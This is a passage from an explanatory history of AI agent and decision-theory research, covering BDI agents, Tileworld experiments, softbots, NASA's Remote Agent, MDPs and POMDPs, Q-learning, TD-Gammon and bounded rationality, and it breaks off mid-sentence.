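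*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes an air traffic control program that has to estimate when aircraft will arrive, put them in order and issue instructions to pilots. The program receives wind readings from only some aircraft, and only at some times, so it needs beliefs about the likely state of the sky. It also needs desires, which are its objectives and may conflict. For example, it may be impossible to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also getting the most out of the runway.

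A program could use decision theory to choose among the possible instructions, but the wind may change while the program is calculating or while the aircraft is carrying out its instructions. Decision theory would then require a new calculation, and a program that recalculates constantly may never act in time. An ordinary program would finish what it had started, even if the landing time it was pursuing had become impossible. Rao and Georgeff's solution is for the program to store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only occasionally.

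They also show how beliefs, desires and intentions relate to a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events with a payoff at the end of each path. Suppose the wind will be strong with probability 0.3 and light with probability 0.7, and the program can tell a pilot to slow down or to circle. We split the tree into two possible worlds, one for each wind, that contain only choices and payoffs. The probabilities of the worlds become the agent's beliefs, and the payoffs become its desires. Its intentions are the paths chosen by a decision rule, such as maximizing expected utility. With good estimates of the probabilities and payoffs, this method gives the same answer as decision theory.

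Such estimates are often unavailable, so Rao and Georgeff also developed a version in which the agent either believes a statement or doesn't, and likewise for desires and intentions. This version is easier to fill in, but it loses information. For example, the program may treat strong wind as possible whether its probability is 5% or 60%.

Their logic also treats the three attitudes as distinct. An agent's intentions should be consistent with its beliefs, but it shouldn't have to intend every consequence it foresees. An air traffic controller may intend to make an aircraft circle, and believe that circling burns fuel, without intending to burn fuel.

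Agents can differ in how firmly they keep their intentions. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds:

- A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intention.
- A single-minded agent gives up an intention when its beliefs change, for example when a new wind reading makes the 19:00 landing impossible.
- An open-minded agent also gives it up when its desires change, for example when the airport decides to give another aircraft priority.

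Rao and Georgeff did not claim that one strategy was best for every purpose. Their air traffic system, OASIS, was being tested at Sydney airport when they wrote.

### The control loop

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, describe a BDI agent's program as a loop:

1. Receive a percept and update the beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the intentions. If not, go straight to step 5.
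3. List the options, given the current beliefs and intentions, and choose which ones to adopt as intentions.
4. If the existing plan is no longer sound, make a new one.
5. Carry out the next action in the plan, remove it from the list, and return to step 1.

Suppose an air traffic program intends to land an aircraft at 19:00, and its plan is to slow the aircraft down and then tell the pilot to descend. After the first instruction, a new wind reading arrives and the program updates its beliefs. If it decides in step 2 that the change doesn't matter, it issues the instruction to descend. If it reconsiders, it may find that the aircraft can't arrive before 19:03, in which case it adopts a new landing time and makes a new plan.

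Step 2 saves effort only if the check takes much less computation than the thinking it avoids. Reconsidering is useful when it changes the agent's intentions; otherwise the agent would have done better to act. Schut and Wooldridge used decision theory to choose between the two. Their agent estimates how much better its next action would be after more thought, subtracts what it would lose by delaying, and reconsiders if the result is positive. It outperformed agents with fixed rules for reconsidering, but Schut and Wooldridge assumed that it already knew how often and in what ways its environment changed. Researchers could therefore combine BDI with decision theory, using expected utility to decide when an agent should reconsider.

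### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated world to test how often an agent should reconsider, and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). The agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and pushes tiles into holes to score points. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best balance between thinking and acting to depend on the environment.

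Suppose the agent is ten steps from a hole that will close after 15 ticks of the clock, and each step takes one tick. If the agent spends another tick reconsidering before each step, the trip takes 20 ticks and the hole closes before the agent arrives. If it walks without reconsidering, it arrives in ten ticks, while the hole is still open. But if the hole closes after three ticks, an agent that never reconsiders wastes the other seven steps.

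*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared "bold" agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments used a simplified Tileworld and varied how fast it changed relative to the agent's speed. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious agents wasted time checking plans that were still good. In rapidly changing worlds, cautious agents tended to do better because they abandoned hopeless plans and noticed new holes. Agents could also do well by reconsidering only after particular events, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

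Martha Pollack later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The original Tileworld had given the agent little to think about, since it had one type of goal and earned the same points however it filled a hole. In the new version, the agent had to manage its fuel and earned more for using tiles that matched the shape of the hole. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

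The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant at nine of the 11. Its advantage was small in slow worlds, where there were few new options and plenty of time to consider them. The advantage grew as the world sped up, because time spent thinking reduced the score more. It shrank in still faster worlds, because the committed agent missed more opportunities. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at most tasks and the difference was no longer significant.

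Pollack presented her results as a replication and extension of Kinny and Georgeff's. Both experiments showed that commitment can help, but in worlds that changed quickly, cautious agents did better in the earlier experiment and not in hers. One possible reason is that her committed agents could still respond to an exceptional opportunity. Her method, which she called filtering, ignores new options that conflict with the current plan unless they seem important enough to override it. The worlds also differed, so the experiments don't give a general rate of change at which an agent should become more cautious. Pollack had made Tileworld artificial so that she could control one factor at a time, and an engineer would need to repeat the tests for a system such as OASIS.

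### Software agents

Brooks argued that AI research should be based on mobile robots. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents in operating systems and databases, which were also real environments. Experimenting with software was cheaper and required less specialised skill than building robots.

At the University of Washington, Etzioni and Daniel Weld built "softbots", or software robots. A user stated a goal, and the softbot planned a sequence of Unix commands and internet services to achieve it. To send a document to someone at another university, for example, it could look up the person's email address and then use it in the next command. The planner worked with incomplete information, so its plans could include actions whose only purpose was to find something out.

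A softbot could also do damage. If its only goal is to free disk space, it can succeed by deleting files its owner needs. In 1994 Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of safeguard. The first is a list of conditions that the agent must not disturb, such as the existence of certain files. The second lets the agent change something temporarily if it restores it afterwards. Softbots chose actions by their predicted results, as in decision theory, but their goals and safeguards were logical conditions. Such a planner needs no utilities, but it cannot weigh minor damage against a large benefit.

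At MIT, Pattie Maes built assistants that learned by watching their users. When a new email arrived, her mail assistant compared features such as the sender and subject with those of earlier messages, then predicted what the user would do. If it found five equally similar messages, and the user had filed four and deleted one, it would predict filing with a confidence of about 0.8. The user set two confidence thresholds, a lower one for making a suggestion and a higher one for acting without asking.

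A calendar assistant used the same method to schedule meetings. In tests, its confidence tended to rise over time for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones. This suggests the thresholds were useful, but it doesn't show how much time the assistant saved.

Decision theory offers a way to set the threshold for acting. If wrongly deleting a message is 99 times as bad as deleting one correctly is good, the assistant should delete without asking only when it is more than 99% certain. In Maes's design, the user chose the threshold directly, without having to state how the harm of a mistake compared with the benefit of a correct action.

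While this work was under way, Ovum published an optimistic forecast for the software-agent industry in the year 2000. Several prominent commercial projects did not last until then. The start-up General Magic developed Telescript, a language for programs that would travel between computers and do business for their owners. AT&T opened a network based on it in 1994 and closed it in 1996. Maes co-founded Firefly, which recommended music by comparing people's tastes. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998 and shut down the service in 1999. Etzioni and Weld's company Netbot made Jango, a shopping agent that compared prices across online shops, and Excite bought the company in 1997.

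Product recommendations and price comparison became common anyway, mostly as website features. So whether Ovum was right depends on whether these features count as agents, and researchers had never agreed on a definition of an agent that would settle this.

### Remote Agent

By the mid-1990s many robot builders were combining reactive control with planning. A typical design had fast reactive skills at the bottom and a slow planner at the top. A program in the middle switched the skills on and off to carry out the plan. NASA's Remote Agent used a similar design to control a spacecraft, Deep Space 1, and added a program for diagnosing faults.

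The planner turned general goals from mission control into a schedule of activities, with some flexibility in their timing. The executive expanded each activity into detailed commands and issued them at the right time. The diagnostic program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's components. It searched for the most likely combination of working and faulty components that would explain the readings, and could then suggest an efficient way to recover.

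In May 1999 Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 while engineers simulated faults. In one test, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The executive tried to turn the camera off and failed, so it requested a new plan, and the planner produced one that allowed for the camera staying on. In another, a thruster valve appeared to be stuck shut, so the program switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster.

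The experiment also exposed a fault in the software. Partway through the first run, Remote Agent failed to shut down the spacecraft's ion engine on schedule. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other because of a timing error that had not appeared in ground tests. Engineers stopped the run and covered the remaining objectives with a new six-hour scenario later that week. Two years earlier, a NASA team had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive, using software that systematically checks the possible orders of events.

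Remote Agent was closer to decision theory than Brooks's robots were, because Livingstone used the probabilities of faults and the costs of recovery. But Remote Agent never calculated the expected utility of the whole mission. Its planner looked for a schedule that met the goals and constraints, and its executive followed that schedule until something went wrong.

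## How does an agent choose actions under uncertainty?

NASA's Remote Agent could accept any schedule that met its goals and constraints, but an agent that maximizes expected utility has to weigh all the possible outcomes of its actions against each other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions a person's preferences must meet for expected utility to represent them. The calculation for a single decision takes a few lines. It gets harder when each choice affects later ones, the agent can't see what state the world is in, or it doesn't know the probabilities.

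### The utility axioms

The axioms concern preferences among gambles. A gamble is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so choosing a medical treatment counts as choosing a gamble. The usual modern version has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
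- Continuity: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is a probability *p* at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if someone prefers A to B, she also prefers "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C is and for any *p* above zero.

By the theorem, anyone who satisfies all four has a utility function such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

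The proof also shows how to find utilities, such as the ones we invented earlier for a doctor's patient. His best outcome is to be healthy and untreated and his worst is to be ill and untreated, so we can set these at 100 and 0. By continuity, being ill and treated is exactly as good for him as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If that gamble has an 80% chance of the best outcome, the utility of being ill and treated is 80. The same method might give 90 for being healthy and treated.

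Suppose the patient has a 0.1 probability of being ill. By the independence axiom, we can replace each outcome of treatment with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Treatment is therefore as good as a gamble with a 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89 chance of the best outcome and a 0.11 chance of the worst. Without treatment, the chance of the best outcome is 0.90. He should prefer the higher chance, which is the same as preferring the higher expected utility.

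The numbers 100 and 0 were arbitrary. We could stretch or shift the scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing any decision. A utility of 80 therefore doesn't mean "twice as good" as 40, and we can't compare it with another person's 80. A person can also dislike risk and still satisfy all of the theorem's axioms. For example, she will prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing if her utility for $40 is more than halfway between her utilities for nothing and $100.

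Independence is the most disputed axiom. In an example based on one the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the 89% of cases where both options pay the same amount, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared amount shouldn't affect which option people prefer, so no utility function fits both preferences.

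In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), Henrion, Breese and Horvitz accept that people depart from decision theory in consistent ways. They see this as a reason to use the theory, just as people use calculators because they are bad at mental arithmetic. AI safety researchers later took up the separate question of whether a machine must satisfy the theory's axioms.

### What is information worth?

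Treatment and no treatment are almost equally good for this patient, so his doctor might want to know more before she decides. Suppose that she can first use a test that is always right:

| | If ill (0.1) | If healthy (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 | 89 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Test, then treat only if ill | 80 | 100 | 98 |

The test raises the best expected utility from 90 to 98, so it is worth up to 8. If its price, discomfort and risk total more than 8 on the same scale, the doctor should decide without it.

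An imperfect test is worth less. The earlier test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 9% of healthy ones. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 100 are ill. Ninety of them test positive and receive treatment, for a utility of 80 each, while the other ten go untreated and score 0. Of the 900 healthy patients, 81 receive needless treatment, at 90 each, and 819 go untreated, at 100 each. The average utility is about 96.4, so this test is worth up to 6.4.

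Information has no value if it can't change the decision. As before, the doctor should treat only if the probability of illness is above one in nine, or about 11.1%. If she can ask a question that will move the probability to either 8% or 11%, the answer will make her beliefs more accurate, but she won't treat the patient either way. Henrion and his co-authors recommend the same standard for deciding how detailed a model should be. Almost any factor might be relevant, so an analyst should ask whether adding one is likely to change the recommended decision.

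### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also contains decisions and utilities. Ovals represent uncertain variables, rectangles represent decisions, and a diamond represents the utility of the outcome. In the doctor's problem, the ovals are Illness and Test result, and the rectangles are Test and Treat. Arrows from Illness and Test lead to Test result. Arrows from Illness, Test and Treat lead to the diamond, because the patient's utility depends on all three.

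There is also an arrow from Test result to Treat. Because Treat is a rectangle, the arrow means that the doctor will know the test result when she decides about treatment, not that the result causes her decision. There is no arrow from Illness to Treat because she can't see the illness directly. Adding one would give her perfect information and an expected utility of 98, while removing the arrow from Test result would lower the expected utility to 90. The value of information is therefore the increase in expected utility from adding the corresponding arrow.

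A program can solve the diagram by working backwards. It finds the best treatment decision for each possible test result, averages the utilities over the results, subtracts the cost of the test, and compares the total with the best it can do without testing.

Henrion and colleagues give a larger example about a patient with chest pain. He must decide whether to have an angiogram, an imaging test of the heart's arteries, and then whether to have bypass surgery, which itself carries a risk of death. The utility combines how long he lives, his quality of life and the cost.

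Such a diagram fits one decision. Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992), in *From knowledge bases to decision models*, describe an airline that must decide whether to replace or repair a smoking aircraft engine. Replacing the engine is expensive but will probably keep the flight on schedule. Repairing it on the aircraft is cheaper but may fail and delay the flight. The probability of a delay also depends on when the flight leaves, whether the airport has spare parts and how busy the mechanics are. A diagram built for one flight treats these as fixed, so it may be wrong for the next. Wellman and his co-authors proposed storing general knowledge about engines and airports, and having a program use it to build a new diagram for each case. Someone still has to write the general knowledge, which was the most expensive part of building an expert system.

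### Markov decision processes

Drawing a separate decision for every step isn't practical for a robot that acts thousands of times. In the 1990s AI researchers adopted a model from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations and equipment. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a Markov decision process (MDP) by four things:

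- a set of states *S*;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T(s, a, s′)*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function *R(s, a)*, the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

The next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the designer has to include any relevant history in the state. A solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state, so the agent still has an action to take when the previous one has an unlikely result.

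If the process never ends, the total reward may be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward that is *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 3.5 now. We can also read γ as the probability that the process continues after each step.

The value of a state, *V(s)*, is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

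V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. An agent that knows these values only has to look one step ahead, because they already include later rewards.

Suppose that a machine is either working or worn. A working machine earns 10 per step and has a 0.5 probability of wearing out. The owner of a worn machine can keep running it, which earns 4 and leaves it worn, or spend a step repairing it, which costs 5 and restores it. Let γ be 0.9. If the owner always repairs a worn machine, the values are:

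V(working) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(working) + 0.5 × V(worn))

V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 × V(working)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(working) = 7.75 + 0.855 × V(working), so V(working) ≈ 53.4 and V(worn) ≈ 43.1. To check the policy, we can calculate the value of running the worn machine for one step and repairing it later. This is 4 + 0.9 × 43.1 ≈ 42.8, slightly less than 43.1, so repairing at once is best.

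At γ = 0.5, the owner should instead leave the machine worn. Running a worn machine forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8, and a working machine is then worth 16, so repair is worth only −5 + 0.5 × 16 = 3. The two choices are equally good at a discount factor of 6/7, or about 0.86. The discount factor is thus part of the agent's preferences, and a designer who chooses it only for mathematical convenience may change the agent's behaviour.

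With thousands of states, solving the equations by hand is impossible. One common method, value iteration, first calculates the best the agent can do with one step left, then uses the result for two steps, and so on. At γ = 0.9, the machine's values begin like this:

| Steps left | Working | Worn, run now | Worn, repair now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 4.00 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 16.30 | 7.60 | 4.00 |
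| 3 | 20.76 | 10.84 | 9.67 |
| 4 | 24.22 | 13.76 | 13.68 |
| 5 | 27.09 | 16.38 | 16.80 |

Repair isn't worthwhile with fewer than five steps left, so if the owner knows when the factory will close, her best policy changes near the end. Without a fixed end, one unchanging policy is enough, and the program can stop once another round barely changes the values.

### When the agent can't see the state

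An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the action it took and the state it reached. For example, a robot's sensors may mistake one kind of junction for another.

The agent handles this by keeping a belief state, a probability for every possible state. After each action, it predicts where it might now be and then corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule:

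new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, a) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × old belief in s

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. It can recognise only the third square, which is its goal, and it starts equally likely to be in any of the other three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. After it moves east once without seeing the goal, its beliefs for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot can infer from not seeing the goal that it is probably in the last square.

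The belief state summarises everything useful in the agent's history, so we can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. An action that provides information is then valuable in the same way as any other action, because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can choose better.

Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate choice under uncertainty with a puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it should listen again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the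 probability that the tiger is there rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7.

When the game continues indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five. An agent that acted on the most likely state would open a door after the first sound and lose on average.

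Solving POMDPs exactly takes a lot of computation. A plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations, so the tiger puzzle has 3 possible plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of these plans are never the best choice, whatever the agent believes. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are worth considering, for example. Kaelbling and her co-authors devoted much of their work to finding the useful plans without listing the rest. Their method still required a list of every state, which would be far too long for most real problems.

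### Planning with many features

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) surveyed ways to avoid such lists. Its example is an office robot that delivers coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe the robot's world: its location and the laboratory's tidiness, which have five values each, and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot has coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. A table of transition probabilities for a single action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries, and each additional yes-or-no feature multiplies the size of the table by four.

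But most actions affect only a few features. If the robot moves to the next room, its new location depends on its old one, and the tidiness of the laboratory changes independently. A Bayesian network can represent this with one set of variables for the present, another for the next step, and arrows between them. For this action, the network needs only 66 numbers.

The tables inside the network often contain patterns too. When the robot tries to deliver coffee, whether the user has an outstanding request afterwards depends on the robot's location, whether it has coffee and whether there was already a request. These make 20 combinations, but three rules cover them all. If the robot is in the office with coffee, it satisfies the request 95% of the time and otherwise spills the coffee. In every other case, an existing request remains, and if there is none, one arrives with probability 0.2.

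Boutilier and colleagues also connected this work to the older logic-based planners. Researchers had long described an action to those planners by listing only the few facts it changes. They had also usually assumed that the agent knew its starting state and that every action had a predictable result. An MDP that meets those conditions and gives a reward only for reaching the goal is a classical planning problem. AI researchers could therefore keep their compact descriptions and add probabilities and rewards.

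A problem with a compact description may still have a complicated solution. The best time to fetch coffee may depend on where the robot is, whether it is carrying mail and how untidy the laboratory is, even if each action is simple to describe. The survey therefore also covers methods that group states, ignore minor features or divide a problem into parts, although the resulting policy is sometimes slightly worse.

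### Learning from rewards

So far, the agent's designer has supplied the transition probabilities and rewards. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives while acting. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does this without estimating the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a number *Q(s, a)* for each state and action, its estimate of the total discounted reward if it takes that action and then chooses as well as possible. After each step, it updates the estimate:

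Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent values repairing the worn machine at 20 and a working machine at 50, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If it pays 5 to repair the machine, this experience suggests a value of −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 40, which makes it 22. The agent does not need to know that a working machine wears out half the time, because about half of its experiences with a working machine will end that way.

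The agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and it begins by running a worn machine. The estimate for running rises above zero, so if the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will keep running the machine and never discover that repairing it brings more reward later. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates approach the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Their proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, but most interesting problems have too many states for such a table.

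### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store in a table. Looking far ahead doesn't work well either. There are 21 dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so every turn can continue in roughly 400 ways, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Gerald Tesauro at IBM replaced the table with a neural network, a program that computes its output through layers of simple units joined by connections with adjustable weights. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the network learned to judge positions by playing against itself.

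The network estimates the probability of each result from a given position. To choose a move, it evaluates the position that each legal move would produce and picks the one with the best expected result. Learning uses Richard Sutton's temporal-difference method, which corrects each prediction using the one that follows:

change in weights = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ × gradient of Yₖ

*Yₜ* is the prediction at step *t*, and the gradient measures how a change in each weight would alter a prediction. If the network's estimate of its chances rises from 50% to 60% after a move, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program adjusts the weights to raise it. The sum covers all positions *k* up to the present one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. With λ = 0.7, for example, a position three steps back gets about a third of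 it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction.

The network began with random weights, so its first games were random and could last thousands of steps instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and won a computer tournament in 1989. Tesauro then gave the network the hand-designed features that Neurogammon used, such as the strength of a blockade, and it became much stronger than any previous program.

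Tesauro tested three versions against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Games | Net result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

A few dozen games are a small sample when dice affect the results, and the opponents changed between versions, so the table is weak evidence for the exact size of each improvement. Expert opinion supports the general result. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played the 40 games against version 2.1, thought the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Another leading player, Kit Woolsey, said its judgement of positions was far better than his own.

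TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls with a move that exposed a piece to attack. TD-Gammon rated moving one of the rearmost pieces more highly, and after some players won tournaments this way, nearly all experts switched. Without those wins, the only evidence for the new move would be games that the program played against itself.

TD-Gammon reached this level partly through learning and partly through features that people had designed. Later versions also looked a little further ahead, and decisions about doubling the stakes used a formula from the 1970s. Backgammon also suits the method because the dice take the program through a wide variety of positions and help to ensure that every game ends, even between players who move at random. For these reasons, Tesauro expected games without dice, such as chess and Go, to be harder.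 He also warned that outside games, it may be impossible to simulate the whole environment or generate unlimited experience.

### Goals instead of utilities

Tesauro didn't have to ask anyone what a win was worth, because the rules of backgammon fix the points. In most decisions, somebody has to supply the utilities, and people seldom think in numbers. A patient might tell his doctor that he wants to walk without pain by summer and would rather avoid hospital. He probably couldn't say what risk of death he would accept for each, and he might change his mind after hearing what the treatment involves. Critics within AI concluded that expected utility required information that people do not have. Planners that use goals need much less information from people.

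We can turn a goal into a utility function by giving success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. The agent then maximizes its probability of success. But it still can't trade one of the patient's wishes against the other, and walking with slight pain counts as no better than not walking.

In the 1990s, researchers in qualitative decision theory tried to reason about preferences without requiring exact numbers. In 1991 Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle suggested treating a goal as a preference that holds when everything else is equal. For example, a patient whose goal is to be treated at home prefers home to hospital if the two are the same in every other respect. The program shouldn't infer from this how much pain he would accept to stay at home, because he hasn't said.

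Some decisions don't require utilities. If one drug works as well as another and has milder side effects, the doctor can choose it because it is better whether or not the patient is ill. Other decisions require only a rough comparison of utilities. Suppose the patient says only that treating a real illness does at least four times as much good as needless treatment does harm. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the probability of illness is above one in five. After the positive test result, that probability is about 53%, so the doctor should treat him. Before the test, when it is 10%, his statement isn't precise enough to determine the better choice, and she has to ask him more.

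The reply to the critics therefore only partly succeeds. People can begin with goals and general preferences, and a program can often rule out many options before it needs numbers. When the remaining options involve a real trade-off, such as less pain for more time in hospital, someone still has to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Researchers proposed hybrid systems, in which a person's general statements limit the possible utility functions and the program calculates with one that fits. If the recommendation seems wrong, the person can correct a statement such as "I prefer to be at home" instead of adjusting a table of numbers. By the end of the decade much of this work was still preliminary, and researchers had paid little attention to how a person's preferences should change during such a conversation.

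## What should an agent do when it cannot compute the best action?

An agent that has all the probabilities and utilities it needs may still not have time to work out which action is best. Researchers proposed four main answers. The agent can stop at the first option that is good enough, take the time spent thinking into account in each decision, or choose its computations one by one according to how much each is likely to improve the decision. Alternatively, the designer can look for the program that performs best on the available hardware.

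### Why perfect rationality is out of reach

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) call an agent perfectly rational if it maximizes its expected utility at every moment. No real machine can do this outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. A chess program could in principle find the best move by following every line of play to the end of the game, but under tournament rules it would run out of time first.

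Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational. It eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started, though in chess it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They also distinguish computable behaviour, which some program produces eventually, from feasible behaviour, which some program produces on time on a particular machine. Perfectly rational behaviour is usually not feasible. With ten possible actions at each step, even a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead.

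### Satisficing

Herbert Simon objected that economists' models ignored the limited time and reasoning power of real people and firms. He proposed studying "bounded rationality", or decision making within those limits. Much of his work concerned satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $300,000, without estimating what later buyers would pay.

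To build a satisficing agent, a designer needs only a way to generate options and an aspiration level. But the agent wastes time if the level is too high and misses opportunities if it is too low. Researchers worked out the best level for certain problems. Russell and Subramanian complain that these researchers adjusted only the level, leaving the rest of the agent's design fixed, and that their work never led to a general method for building agents.

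### Counting the cost of thinking

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality was maximizing expected utility without counting those costs. To apply Good's type II definition, a designer must know how decisions improve with thought and how delay reduces utility.

Suppose that after *t* seconds of thought, the quality of an agent's decision is 100(1 − e⁻ᵗ), and that each second costs 10:

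net value = 100(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − 10t

| Seconds of thought | Quality | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 10 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 86.5 | 20 | 66.5 |
| 2.3 | 90.0 | 23 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 95.0 | 30 | 65.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 50 | 49.3 |

Thinking improves the decision's quality by 100e⁻ᵗ per second, so it is worth continuing while that rate is above 10. The rate falls to 10 at t = ln 10, or about 2.3 seconds. The agent should then act, with a quality of 90 and a net value of about 67. If it waited for a perfect decision, it would never act, because the quality never reaches 100.

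A satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 90 would stop at the same moment. But if the cost rises to 50 per second, the best time to stop falls to 0.7 seconds, when the quality is 50. The satisficing agent would still wait for 90 and finish with a net value of about −25.

### Anytime algorithms

An agent can stop computing early only if it has an answer ready, but many algorithms produce nothing until they finish. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithms" for those that can stop at any point with an answer and give better answers the longer they run. An agent should also be able to pause and resume them with little overhead. A chess program works this way if it searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from its last complete search.

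Dean and Boddy describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A performance profile shows how the quality of an answer improves with time, as the formula in the last example does.

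When several objects are on the belt, the robot must also divide its time between them. Suppose two objects will leave the belt in two seconds, and the profile for each is 100(1 − e⁻ᵗ). Spending both seconds on one object gives a total of 86.5, while spending one second on each gives 126.4, because the first second of analysis improves an answer more than the next. When improvement slows like this, Dean and Boddy's method gives each small slice of time to the object whose answer will gain most from it. They assumed that the value of one response doesn't depend on the others, and they didn't count the time needed to draw up the schedule.

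Eric Horvitz had developed a similar idea, flexible computation, the year before. He defined the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the extra computation. His program Protos used this value to decide how precisely to calculate the probabilities in a medical network before acting. For example, it should stop calculating once the probability of illness is clearly above the level that justifies treatment.

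### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended this from the question of when to stop to the question of what to compute next. In their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), they treated each step of computation as an action with a utility of its own. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the book's central chapter, gives the value of a computation *S* as its expected benefit minus the cost of the time it takes:

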